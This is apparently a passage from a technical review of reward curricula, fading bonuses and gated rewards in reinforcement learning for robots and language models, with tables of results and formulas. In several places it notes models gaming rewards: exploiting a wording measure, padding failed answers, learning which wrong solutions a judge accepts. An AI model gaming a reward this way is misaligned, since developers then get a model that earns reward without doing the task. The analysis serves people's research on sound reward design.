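| Mobile robot (average over three weights) | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| ManiSkill3 (w = 0.25) | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, but each condition had only three training runs. They were largest where the agent could learn the task but the behaviour terms discouraged exploration. In the spinning task, for example, SAC's average total reward rose from 0.44 to 0.83. On some tasks the total reward fell slightly, mostly where the ordinary agent collected behaviour rewards without learning the task.

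A curriculum can't make up for a final reward that favours the wrong behaviour. With w = 0.75, success on ManiSkill3 was close to zero with or without the first stage. This can happen when an agent gets more reward from the behaviour terms alone than from completing the task. The SAC agent could do this on the mobile robot when r_task included the reward for reaching the goal, because the weight on that reward halved in the second stage. The researchers fixed this by leaving the goal reward outside the weighting.

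The timing of the switch mattered less. Results were similar whether the switch followed one of several automatic rules or came at a fixed point, after 500,000 or 1 million of the 2 million steps. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse, but still beat using the full reward from the start. Raising the weight instantly worked nearly as well as raising it over 200,000 steps. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this is because the task reward remains part of the full reward, so both stages encourage some of the same behavior.

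Most of the benefit probably comes from what the agent learns in the first stage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version by erasing either the networks or the stored experience at the switch. Erasing the networks greatly reduced performance, while erasing the experience had little effect. In the 2026 version, agents recovered from either erasure, but training was less steady. This later test used only two runs on each of two tasks, so it is weak evidence that the stored experience matters.

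The approach doesn't always work. The 2024 paper reports that some policies that succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. It also cites a three-stage reward curriculum for autonomous trucks that its developers found largely ineffective.

### From sparse to dense

Park and colleagues argue for starting with a sparse reward and adding a dense one later. They compare this to toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals, and to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Rats that first explored a maze without food did better once food appeared than rats that had received it from the beginning.

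The dense reward is potential-based, with a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. In theory, every stage then has the same best policies, so the order of the stages affects only how the agent learns. This isn't strictly guaranteed, because the published algorithm doesn't set the final potential to zero, but the extra reward favours attempts that end near the goal.

They compared four schedules, running each at least six times per task. The reward changed after roughly a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. The table shows scores for five of their seven tasks, and each task has a different scale.

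| Task | Sparse to dense, best timing | Sparse to dense, worst timing | Dense throughout | Sparse throughout | Dense to sparse, best timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 168.9 | 63.4 | 139.7 | 142.5 | 142.4 |
| Cart-pole with moving goals | 14.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 94.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cross maze, second goal | 77.2 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 25.8 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

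Switching from sparse to dense rewards did best on every task when the switch was timed best. But this takes the best of three timings, while each fixed reward had only one setting. With the worst timing, switching did about as well as the dense reward on the robot arm and the cross maze, and worse on the lunar lander and cart-pole.

In the robot arm experiment, agents that had only the sparse reward scored zero, so the sparse stage probably offered almost no reward to learn from. Its benefit, if real, must come from something else, such as the varied movements the agent tried before the dense reward began. This would fit Tolman's explanation, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

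How much the agent has learned by the time of the switch probably matters more than the order of the rewards, so the poor results for dense to sparse don't show that fading out help is a mistake. All three switches came in the first quarter of training, and on the robot arm the agent may not yet have learned to reach the target when the dense reward ended. The exploration reward in self-play also ended early, but by then the agents could stand and move, and had a real chance of winning.

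Park and colleagues also claim that their sparse-to-dense order leads to smoother loss landscapes and wider minima, or solutions that still work after small changes to the network's parameters. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the policy's loss when the parameters move by a distance of up to 0.02. The figures don't support the claim well. On the robot arm, the best sparse-to-dense agents had a sharpness of 0.61, compared with 0.09 for agents trained only on the sparse reward, which never succeeded. Low sharpness isn't evidence of a good policy, because a policy that has learned nothing can be in a very flat region. On the lunar lander, sharpness was 7.5 for the best sparse-to-dense schedule and 8.7 for the dense reward, a difference well within the variation between runs, and another sparse-to-dense schedule averaged 1,232.

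### Why a moving reward can mislead the critic

SAC and TD3 rely on a critic, a network that estimates future reward. When the reward changes, the critic's estimates become outdated. Training corrects them gradually because each estimate depends partly on other outdated estimates.

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step for staying upright and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The correct value of standing is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the bonus disappears at once, the correct value drops to 0, but each update V ← r + γV removes only 1% of the error. If the bonus instead fades evenly over 100 updates, the estimate is still about 6.3 when the bonus reaches zero. If it fades over 1,000 updates, the estimate is about 1.0 at that point. Actions that earned more of the old bonus keep a larger error, so the agent goes on preferring them for a while. An error shared equally by all actions would not affect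 its choices, because it only compares their values.

Algorithms such as SAC also keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Freitag and colleagues use a buffer of 1 million transitions and raise the behaviour weight over 200,000 steps. If the buffer is full when the rise ends, 80% of its contents come from the first stage. They therefore store the task and behaviour rewards separately and combine them with the current weight each time the agent trains on a transition. Park and colleagues store only the combined reward, so after the switch their critic learns from a mixture of old and new rewards until the old transitions leave the buffer.

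Rescoring the buffer makes all the rewards consistent at any one moment, but the same transition will have a different reward later, so the critic's target still changes. According to Bahrpeyma, no storage method solves every part of the problem without a drawback. Keeping the original rewards preserves an accurate record but mixes rewards from different times. Emptying the buffer whenever the reward changes avoids this mixing but wastes data. Changing the reward slowly limits the errors without removing them, and no general theory establishes how slow the change must be. The two-stage robots tolerated even an instant change, but they could rescore their old experience, and the old and new rewards had much in common.

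### What carries over to language models

GRPO avoids much of this difficulty because it usually trains on fresh rollouts and has no critic. Removing a bonus that all rollouts in a group earned equally doesn't change their advantages. When training a language model, PPO still uses a critic, which can lag behind when the reward changes, and anyone who reuses old rollouts has to decide whether to rescore them.

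Fading a bonus raises a different problem in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When all the rollouts in a group are wrong, only the bonus varies, so the division cancels its weight, as with the mixed rewards on GSM8K. The bonus therefore fades as intended on problems the model sometimes solves, but on problems it never solves, the bonus keeps its full effect until its weight reaches zero. To make it fade gradually there too, a developer would have to leave out the division or directly reduce the bonus's share of the advantage.

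Training on fresh rollouts also doesn't erase what the policy learned from the earlier reward. If the first stage has made a model's answers nearly identical, the next stage has few different answers to reinforce, even if its reward is exactly the one the developer wants. The robotics experiments suggest changing the reward only after the agent has learned the basic skill. For a language model, the change should probably also come before its answers lose their variety.

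## Changing the reward during the training of language models

In *ExpRL* (2026), Xiang, Setlur and colleagues present the strongest case for a reward schedule in language models. They first rewarded a model for partial progress on mathematics problems it had failed to solve, then trained it with an ordinary outcome reward. It scored 63.41% on AIME 2026, versus 58.75% for a model given the outcome reward in both stages. Other schedules fade out a bonus for using tools, add a penalty for long answers, or adjust the reward to the model's success rate. These have also produced gains, but few of the experiments show whether the gains came from changing the reward during training or from the reward itself.

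### Partial credit from a judge with the solution

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 64 attempts at each training problem. The problems came with human-written solutions, and some were from *POPE*, which gave the model the opening of the solution as a hint. Xiang and colleagues show the solution only to a judge, a second copy of the same Qwen model, which uses it as a marking guide. The method relies on checking being easier than solving. A model that can't find a proof may still recognise that an attempt contains half of one.

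The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and the trainer converts it to a reward s = (score − 1)/4. The judge's instructions are to verify and not to solve, so it should not fill in missing steps or correct mistakes.

ExpRL has two versions. ExpRL-Outcome scores the full rollout once and trains with GRPO, so its reward is dense only in the sense of being graded. If all ten rollouts for a problem fail, the ones that got furthest can still score above the others. ExpRL-Process cuts the rollout at the headings the model writes between steps, scores the text up to each cut, and gives each segment its own advantage:

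A_1 = s_1 − s_T

A_t = s_t − s_{t−1} for t > 1

Here s_t is the score after segment t, and T is the number of segments. This first stage lasted 230 steps. The second stage used GRPO with an outcome reward for 500 steps on the same family of problems.

### Segment advantages that sum to zero

The advantages from the second segment on add up to s_T − s_1, because the scores in between cancel. The first segment's advantage is s_1 − s_T, so the advantages over the whole rollout sum to zero. The table shows two invented solutions with three segments each.

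| | Scores | First segment | Second segment | Third segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving solution | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Declining solution | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The process version therefore shifts credit between the segments of a rollout. It doesn't favour good rollouts over bad ones as a whole, which is what an outcome reward does. (The total is zero when each segment counts once. Every token in a segment gets that segment's advantage, so long segments have more influence on the update.)

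Oddly, the formula gives the opening of the successful solution an advantage of −0.75 and the opening of the failed one +0.5. Xiang and colleagues subtract s_T to keep the first advantage about as large as the later ones, so that it doesn't dominate the update. If the judge's early scores predicted the final score accurately, the first advantage would average zero and do no harm. But a judge that treats steps not yet written as missing will tend to score openings low, and then the formula discourages openings that lead to good solutions. This may matter little in practice, because subtracting the group's average score instead gave similar results after the first stage.

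A rollout with only one segment gets an advantage of zero, since s_1 and s_T are then the same score. Such rollouts became common because the model, which usually wrote several headings before training, often wrote one or none after training with the process reward. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a rule that gave no reward to rollouts longer than 16,384 tokens, because a related model they trained without the rule kept writing headings.

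It is also unclear what the judge scored. The paper defines s_t as the score for everything up to a cut, but the judge was instructed to assess whether a single step would be a useful next one. If the judge scored steps in isolation, the difference between two scores would not measure progress, and a good step after an excellent one would get a negative advantage.

### What the first stage added

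The table gives the percentage of correct answers after both stages. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that receives the reference solution, and training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 46.5 | 51.4 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Imitating the solutions | 26.6 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
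| Outcome reward | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 55.6 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 35.2 |
| ExpRL-Outcome | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| ExpRL-Process | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

The 4.66-point lead on AIME 2026 is about 1.4 of the 30 problems, and a second training run might well have given a different figure. Stronger evidence is that both versions beat the outcome reward on all four benchmarks, ExpRL-Outcome by 2.6 to 6.2 points. ExpRL-Outcome's lead also grew during the second stage on every benchmark except AIME 2026, even though both models were by then training on the same reward. This fits the claim that partial credit prepares a model to learn more from an outcome reward later.

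Xiang and colleagues attribute the gain to broader coverage, meaning that the model can reach a correct solution to more problems. Their evidence for this is weaker. After the first stage, ExpRL-Process had raised pass@1 on AIME 2026 from 51.5% to 57.5%, but pass@16 only from 80.3% to 81.1%. The model had mostly become more reliable on new problems it could already sometimes solve. Pass@16 rose by about 1.5 to 3 points on the other three benchmarks. On the training problems, the number the model never solved fell fastest with the process reward.

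During the first stage, entropy dropped substantially under the outcome reward but stayed level or rose under both versions of ExpRL, so the second stage began with more varied rollouts to compare after ExpRL.

No run in the experiment keeps the judge's reward through both stages, so the experiment shows that a dense first stage helps, but not that switching rewards does. The comparison is also uneven in resources, because the outcome-reward model trained without a judge or reference solutions. Experiments on TravelPlanner, a travel-planning benchmark, compare staged and fixed rewards more directly.

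### How much the judge depends on the reference

There is still good reason to expect the switch to matter, because the judge makes many mistakes. Xiang and colleagues measured its error as the average of how often it gave a wrong rollout a 4 or 5 and how often it gave a correct one a 3 or less. Random scoring would give an error of about 50%. The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Judge | Right reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
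|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

Once the judge reached a minimum size, having the reference mattered far more than having a larger judge. But the test measures only whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much easier with a reference that contains the answer. ExpRL also requires the judge to rank failed attempts by how far they got, which the test doesn't measure. A separate check compared the judge's scores for partial solutions with 32 continuations from each cutoff point. These scores were noisier but broadly followed the chance of success.

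An error rate near 18% may be acceptable for a few hundred steps, while the model rarely succeeds and any ranking of its failures is useful. In a longer run, the model would have more time to learn which wrong solutions the judge accepts. The second stage removes this risk by going back to an exact check of the answer.

Coding was an exception, with an outcome reward working better than ExpRL-Outcome. In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,001 mathematics, science and programming problems, using a 4-billion-parameter judge and only the first stage. ExpRL-Outcome raised average accuracy in mathematics from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for the outcome reward. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ExpRL-Outcome raised accuracy from 36.5% to 41.9%, while the outcome reward reached 55.0%.

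The judge was more accurate on code than on mathematics, so its errors don't explain this. Its error was 9.7% with the right reference, 8.2% with none and 10.0% with a wrong one. Xiang and colleagues point out that an unfinished program may not run, that correct programs can look very different from the reference, and that running the code already gives a strong reward. The model's initial ability probably mattered too, since it could already solve over a third of the benchmark in one attempt. If it did about as well on the training problems, many groups would have contained both successes and failures, so partial credit would have added less.

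### Tools first, answers second

ExpRL's first stage rewards progress towards the same goal as the second. A first stage can also teach a separate skill that the model will need later. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that answers questions about images and can zoom in, rotate or flip the image, and draw lines or points on it. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the first stage rewards only good tool use and the second rewards only correct answers.

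The tool rewards compare each action with a known target. For zooming, the target is a box around the relevant object, and the reward is

2TP / (2TP + 0.1 FP + FN)

where TP is the part of the target inside the crop, FP is the surplus area in the crop and FN is the part of the target it misses. The small weight on FP makes the reward forgiving of crops that are too large. A crop that contains the whole target but is four times its size scores 0.87, while one that covers exactly half the target and nothing else scores 0.67. With equal weights, the larger crop would score only 0.4.

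Half of the tool reward depends on the best image the model produced at any point, which encourages it to experiment. The other half depends on the image the model names in its answer, so it also has to recognise which attempt worked.

When Dong and colleagues trained on tool rewards and answer rewards together, the model often went back to reasoning in text alone. A model that uses tools poorly can probably earn the answer reward more easily without them, so the rewards give it little incentive to practise. Dong and colleagues also tried rewarding tool use before answers, while Freitag and colleagues rewarded robots for the task first and good behaviour second. Both groups delayed the reward that would discourage early practice.

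The method needs a target for every tool action. For rotation, developers can easily create targets by turning images themselves and recording the angles. The correct tool call is harder to specify in an open-ended task, where several sequences of calls might work.

### Fading out a bonus for tool calls

A simpler approach is to reward the model for using tools at all and reduce the reward over time. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, used this in SPEAR, a method for training models that act over many turns. For mathematics problems, the model could write and run programs. Its reward was

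R = R_outcome + μR_tool + R_format

R_outcome is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. R_tool is 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1, and R_format is 0.1 for correct formatting. The weight μ falls from 1 to 0 over the first 200 steps along a cosine curve:

μ = ½(1 + cos(πt/200))

Training curves for Qwen2.5-32B show why the bonus helps early and hurts later. Without it, the model's first programs often failed because of missing imports, undefined variables or wrong indentation, and the model soon stopped using code. With a constant bonus, it learned to use code but made more and more calls until it ran out of space before answering, and its accuracy fell. With the fading bonus, it learned to use code, and training then focused on accuracy.

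The constant bonus failed even though a correct answer with no tool calls always earns more than a wrong answer with ten. Suppose reasoning in text is right 60% of the time and earns no bonus, while making ten calls is right 20% of the time and earns the full bonus. The outcome reward averages 0.2 for text and −0.6 for ten calls. At full weight, the bonus raises the average for ten calls to 0.4, so training favours the less accurate approach. Once the bonus's weight, μ, drops below 0.8, at about step 59, training favours reasoning in text.

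For SPEAR, Qin and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which lets the bonus fade on unsolved problems too.

Adding the fading bonus raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 0.5 to 5.0 points over no bonus in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, each trained with two length limits. The only evidence against a constant bonus comes from one model's training curves. The fading bonus also lowered performance in some cases. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks, adding it reduced success under GRPO from 90.6% to 85.2%. The paper recommends a shorter fade, or almost none, for a model that already uses its tools well.

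### When fading starts too early

He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, faded out several rewards near the end of training. Their 3-billion-parameter model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times per question. The reward is

R_answer + a_t(0.6 R_thinking + 0.3 R_evidence + 0.3 R_reflection)

R_answer measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A judge scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. It also gives 1 point if the search results and reasoning contain enough information for the answer. R_reflection is 1 if the model corrects a wrong answer and −1 if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

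At full weight, these extra rewards nearly match the answer in importance. A wrong answer with perfect scores for thinking and evidence earns 0.9, while a correct answer that scores zero on both earns 1. The weight therefore falls late in training:

a_t = 1/(1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

where T is the total number of steps. In a run of 200 steps, the weight is practically 1 at step 100, 0.88 at step 160, 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. The drop takes the same number of steps however long the run is, so a short run ends with a substantial part of the extra reward still in place.

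He and colleagues compared this schedule with several others. Reducing the weight linearly from the start did worst, losing an average of 2.35 points of exact-match accuracy across four sets of questions. They conclude that the extra rewards faded too early. A constant weight was fairly stable but not the best, so a badly timed schedule can be worse than none. Their own schedule came first or second on every set, but the differences are small for test sets of 125 to 500 questions. Discarding groups whose answers were all right or all wrong mattered much more. Without that filter, training collapsed and accuracy fell by about 23 points.

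SPEAR's bonus starts to fade immediately, which seems to work well, whereas an early fade hurt the search model. This is probably because the two rewards measure different things. A model can make pointless tool calls as easily as useful ones, so SPEAR's bonus for the number of calls soon stops being informative. The search model's score for sound reasoning and sufficient evidence stays closer to the real goal and can help for longer. If so, the right time to remove a reward depends on how easily the model can raise it without improving.

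### Rewards that become stricter

A schedule can also start with a lenient reward and tighten it. Tool-Zero (2025), a method for teaching models to call software tools, scores calls more strictly as training proceeds. Suppose a model picks the right tool but gets one of four arguments wrong. Lenient scoring might give this call 0.75, which separates it from rollouts that chose the wrong tool. Later, strict scoring gives it nothing unless the whole call is right. A call with one wrong argument may be useless in practice, and continued partial credit would weaken the incentive to fix it.

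The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi k1.5 (2025) with a penalty meant to stop answers from growing too long. In early experiments the penalty slowed learning at the start, so the company trained without it first and then applied it at a constant strength. DeepSeek similarly waited until the end of the final stage of training *DeepSeek-R1* to use rewards based on human preferences, in order to limit reward hacking.

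Both of these large training runs delay a reward that could do harm if it applied from the start. Unlike ExpRL, neither begins with partial credit and then moves to an outcome reward. The runs show that leading developers consider the timing of a reward important, but they give little evidence on whether partial credit in a first stage would help at that scale.

### Following competence instead of the clock

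A fixed schedule changes the reward for every problem at the same step, although the model may have mastered some problems and not yet solved others. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, let the reward depend on the model's current success rate on each problem. They call the method Thickening-to-Thinning, because it encourages longer attempts at problems the model fails and shorter solutions to those it has mastered. The reward is

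1 − α s p for a correct answer

α s(1 − p) for a wrong answer

Here p is the share of correct rollouts in the current group, and s is a length score that rises from 0 for short rollouts to 1 for long ones. The constant α is below 0.5, so every correct answer gets a reward above 0.5 and every wrong answer gets a reward below 0.5.

The table shows the rewards in a group of eight with α = 0.2.

| | One of eight correct | Seven of eight correct |
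|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Long correct answer | 0.975 | 0.825 |
| Long wrong answer | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Short wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Length helps on the hard problem, mainly among the wrong answers, and hurts on the easy one, mainly among the correct answers.

Because p changes with the model, training doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed expected reward. Lin and colleagues proved that the average update has two parts. The first is the gradient of p + α s̄(1 − p), where p is now the true success rate and s̄ is the average length score. For any given s̄, this is highest when every answer is correct. The second favours correct answers that are shorter than average. Correctness therefore remains the main target, although the proof doesn't guarantee stable training.

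The method beat GRPO in most comparisons. With Qwen3-14B, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 39.6% and pass@64 from 56.1% to 59.6%. On the AIME 2024 problems that both versions solved, the average solution shrank from 1,804 tokens to 1,327. The gains were smaller for most of the other models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored two points lower on MATH-500 than it did with GRPO.

The success rate p contributed little. Lin and colleagues tested a version without it, which gives 1 − αs for correct answers and αs for wrong ones. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-3B.

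| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 47.4% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 49.1% |
| Length rule without p | 49.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 56.2% |
| Full method | 49.8% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |

Removing p cost between 0.2 and 1.2 points across pass@1 and pass@64. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from a formula that never changes. That formula still has some of the effect of a schedule, because more answers fall under the rule for correct ones as the model improves. (Progressive Reward Shaping, despite its name, also has its stages in the formula and not in time.)

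Rewarding long failures is risky because the model can increase its reward by padding an attempt as well as by exploring a new idea. When all the rollouts for a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. A small α doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to pad, because under standard GRPO α cancels in such groups, as the weight of a fading bonus does, and the longest failures get a full-sized positive advantage. The shorter solutions in the experiments suggest that padding didn't become dominant, but the experiments measured solution length only on problems the model solved.

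### From a large teacher to a small student

The sparse-to-dense principle, proposed in 2026, seems to recommend the opposite of ExpRL. Developers first train a large model with a sparse outcome reward, then use it to teach a small model. The small model receives dense feedback because the teacher's probabilities provide a target at every token.

The two approaches are compatible, because ExpRL applies the rewards in sequence to one model, while the sparse-to-dense principle divides them between two models. An outcome reward is informative for a model that sometimes succeeds. A large teacher may succeed sometimes from the start, but a small model facing hard problems may not, and then it needs denser feedback first. That feedback comes from a judge with a reference solution in ExpRL and from a trained teacher under the sparse-to-dense principle.

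In *ExpRL*, self-distillation gave the student dense feedback from a teacher but did no better than an outcome reward on AIME 2026. The teacher was the untrained model with access to the solution, so this result may not apply to a stronger model that has learned to solve the problems itself. Xiang and colleagues think the result was weak partly because the teacher's predictions were far from the student's at the start. A large teacher could cause the same difficulty if it reasons in ways the student can't yet reproduce.

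A developer could use both methods in sequence. If even the large model cannot solve the hardest problems, the developer could first train it with partial credit from a judge, then switch to the outcome reward. The small model could then learn from the large one.

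## Layering rewards so that one level unlocks the next

A reward schedule needs a switching time, and He and colleagues found with their search model that a poorly timed switch can do worse than a constant reward. A layered reward needs no switching time, because each level opens for any rollout that meets the requirement below it. While many rollouts fail the first requirement, it accounts for most of the differences in reward. Once nearly all of them meet it, most of the differences come from the next level. This can happen at different times for different problems, so a model can be improving its answers to one question while it is still learning to call a tool for another.

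Papers use "hierarchical" for two kinds of levels. Some are requirements for a whole rollout, such as correct formatting, a sound process and a right answer. Others are parts of the rollout's text, such as tokens, steps and plans. Methods built on levels of text give some parts of the rollout more credit than others, usually without making one level unlock the next.

Rewards that unlock in order are older than language-model training. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to name a few states that an agent should pass through on the way to its goal. Their potential function is a constant times the number of these subgoals the agent has reached in order. Shaping rewards with a potential function leaves the best policy unchanged, and agents learned faster in two navigation tasks and a robot picking task. In 2018,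 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, a diagram of stages that each have their own reward. For example, a robot that has to collect and deliver a parcel earns nothing for reaching the destination until the machine has recorded the pickup.

### Progressive Reward Shaping

Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, trained models that answer questions with search tools at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. For short answers, their reward has three components:

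- The process reward is −1 if a program can't read one of the tool calls, 0 if it can read the calls but not the final answer, and 1 if it can read everything.
- The format reward is 0.1 if every part of the output is inside the right tags, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer reward, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the wording matches the correct answer.

The answer reward counts only if the process reward is 1. The table scores four invented rollouts.

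| Rollout | Process | Format | Answer | Total | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable tool call, wrong answer | −1 | 0.1 | locked | −0.9 | 0 |
| Readable calls, no readable answer | 0 | 0 | locked | 0 | 0 |
| Everything readable, wrong answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Everything readable, right answer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |

The layered reward ranks the three failures, which all score the same under the binary reward. The answer reward also gives credit for partial matches. If the correct answer is "Barack Obama", "Obama" earns about 0.37.

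But the gate can also score a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose a model makes one unreadable call, tries again and answers correctly. That rollout gets −0.9, two points less than one with clean calls and a wrong answer. This may be acceptable while the model is learning to write tool calls, but an agent also needs to recover from its mistakes.

For long answers, models learned to exploit the wording measure, so Su and colleagues put another level in front of it. A judge first checks that the answer rests on facts, and the wording counts only if the answer passes. They also give a general formula for any number of levels:

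R = R₁ + 1[R₁ ≥ ε₁] σ(R₂) + 1[R₁ ≥ ε₁ and R₂ ≥ ε₂] σ(R₃) + …

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the thresholds ε set when a level opens. The sigmoid function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so opening a level always adds to the reward. But if R₂ runs from 0 to 1, σ(R₂) runs only from 0.50 to 0.73, so even the worst result on the new level earns most of that level's maximum reward. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. The versions for short and long answers avoid it because they don't use the sigmoid.

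The table compares the layered reward with a binary reward, both used with GRPO. It reports exact-match scores averaged over seven question sets for short answers, and the share of answers that agreed with a reference for long ones.

| Task and model | Binary reward | Layered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, Qwen2.5-3B | 33.90% | 34.83% |
| Short answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.55% | 38.97% |
| Long answers, Qwen3-8B | 51.80% | 52.46% |
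| Long answers, Qwen3-14B | 72.55% | 73.00% |

All four gains are below one point. The last row also contains an error. The paper reports gains of at least 1.66 points on each of the three types of question, so their average can't have risen by only 0.45. The largest improvement was in the share of Qwen3-8B's answers without hallucinations, which rose from 68.7% to 83.9%. All of that improvement came from questions with several parts, and the share fell slightly on the other two types.

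With the binary reward, about 60% of the problems in each batch produced no update. The layered reward greatly reduced this share, but the extra updates improved accuracy only a little, perhaps because many of them concerned tool calls and formatting. Replacing uninformative problems with repeats of informative ones from the same batch helped more, raising Qwen3-14B's score on long answers from 73.0% to 76.9%.

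### Gated and additive rewards in MATCH

Su and colleagues didn't compare their reward with a plain sum of the same components, so their results can't show whether the gate helps. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It rewards a tool call on three levels: 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values. Each level counts only if the earlier ones are correct.

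Suppose a user asks for Monday's weather in Paris. A call to the weather tool with the right argument names but the wrong day earns 0.7, but a call to a hotel tool with the right city and date earns nothing. A plain sum with the same weights would give the hotel call 0.6, although its arguments are useless with the wrong tool.

MATCH combines this reward with an adaptive task curriculum. It estimates each problem's difficulty from its recent rewards, then trains on problems near the current average plus a share of the hardest ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two tool-use benchmarks, with and without the curriculum.

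| Training problems | Reward | API-Bank | BFCL V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive curriculum | Gated | 72.19% | 62.87% |
| Adaptive curriculum | Additive | 65.33% | 60.05% |
| Adaptive curriculum | Binary | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| All problems | Gated | 66.67% | 59.62% |
| All problems | Additive | 64.32% | 57.73% |
| All problems | Binary | 60.47% | 53.91% |

The gated reward did best in every comparison. It led the additive reward by about two points without the curriculum, and by 6.9 and 2.8 points with it. The additive reward comes from an earlier method, ToolRL, and uses a different scale, so the gate may not account for the whole lead.

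All three levels contributed. Under the curriculum, accuracy on API-Bank was 64.2% when only the tool's name earned points, 69.5% when argument names counted too, and 72.2% with all three levels. The exact weights mattered less, since seven ways of dividing the points gave accuracies between 69.3% and 72.5%, all higher than with the additive reward.

The size of the gain is less certain. Starting the curriculum with random difficulty estimates cut accuracy on API-Bank by 6.4 points, nearly as much as switching to the additive reward, even though training later updated those estimates. MATCH beat ToolRL's published results by 7.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 6.5 points with Llama-3.2-3B, but by only 0.7 and 1.2 points with two smaller Qwen models.

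### Quality after correctness in SCOPE-RL

Su and colleagues put the easiest requirement first. A developer can also put the hardest first, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for being short or tidy. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) applies this order to agents that repair software, whose points for well-formed actions depend on whether the repair works. Verma points out that if success is rare, the gate removes nearly all the extra feedback and leaves the model with a sparse reward again.

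Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, deal with this by training in two stages. The first raises the success rate. When fewer than half of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, the model gets a version split into sub-questions, which a teacher model has written in advance. The trainer knows the answers to the sub-questions but doesn't show them to the model. With m sub-questions, the reward is

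R = 0.5 × (sub-answers correct before the first mistake)/m + 0.5 if every answer is correct, including the final one

If the model gets the third of four sub-questions wrong, it earns 0.25 even if its final answer is right. A rollout with four correct sub-answers and a wrong final answer earns 0.5. The gate stops the model from earning reward for lucky guesses later in the chain, but it also penalises a valid solution that differs from the teacher's.

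The second stage returns to the original problems. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

Q = S × Φ × κ

A judge labels every step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. S is the share of useful steps, Φ shrinks as the other four kinds become more common, and κ falls slowly as the number of steps rises. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

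| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | GRPO | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | First stage only | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math | Both stages | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | GRPO | 53.58% | 59.73% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | First stage only | 62.36% | 61.92% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Both stages | 64.79% | 66.47% | 5,994 |

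Most of the accuracy came from the first stage. The GRPO baseline had the same total number of updates but no teacher to break up the problems. It also mattered which problems were split. On DAPO-Math, splitting every problem into sub-questions reached only 58.5%, and choosing which ones to split by fixed difficulty labels reached 58.9%.

The second stage mainly made solutions shorter and more direct, and its ablations suggest that even a gated quality reward can harm accuracy. The full method started this stage at 65.9% and ended slightly higher. All the altered rewards ended lower:

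| Second-stage reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
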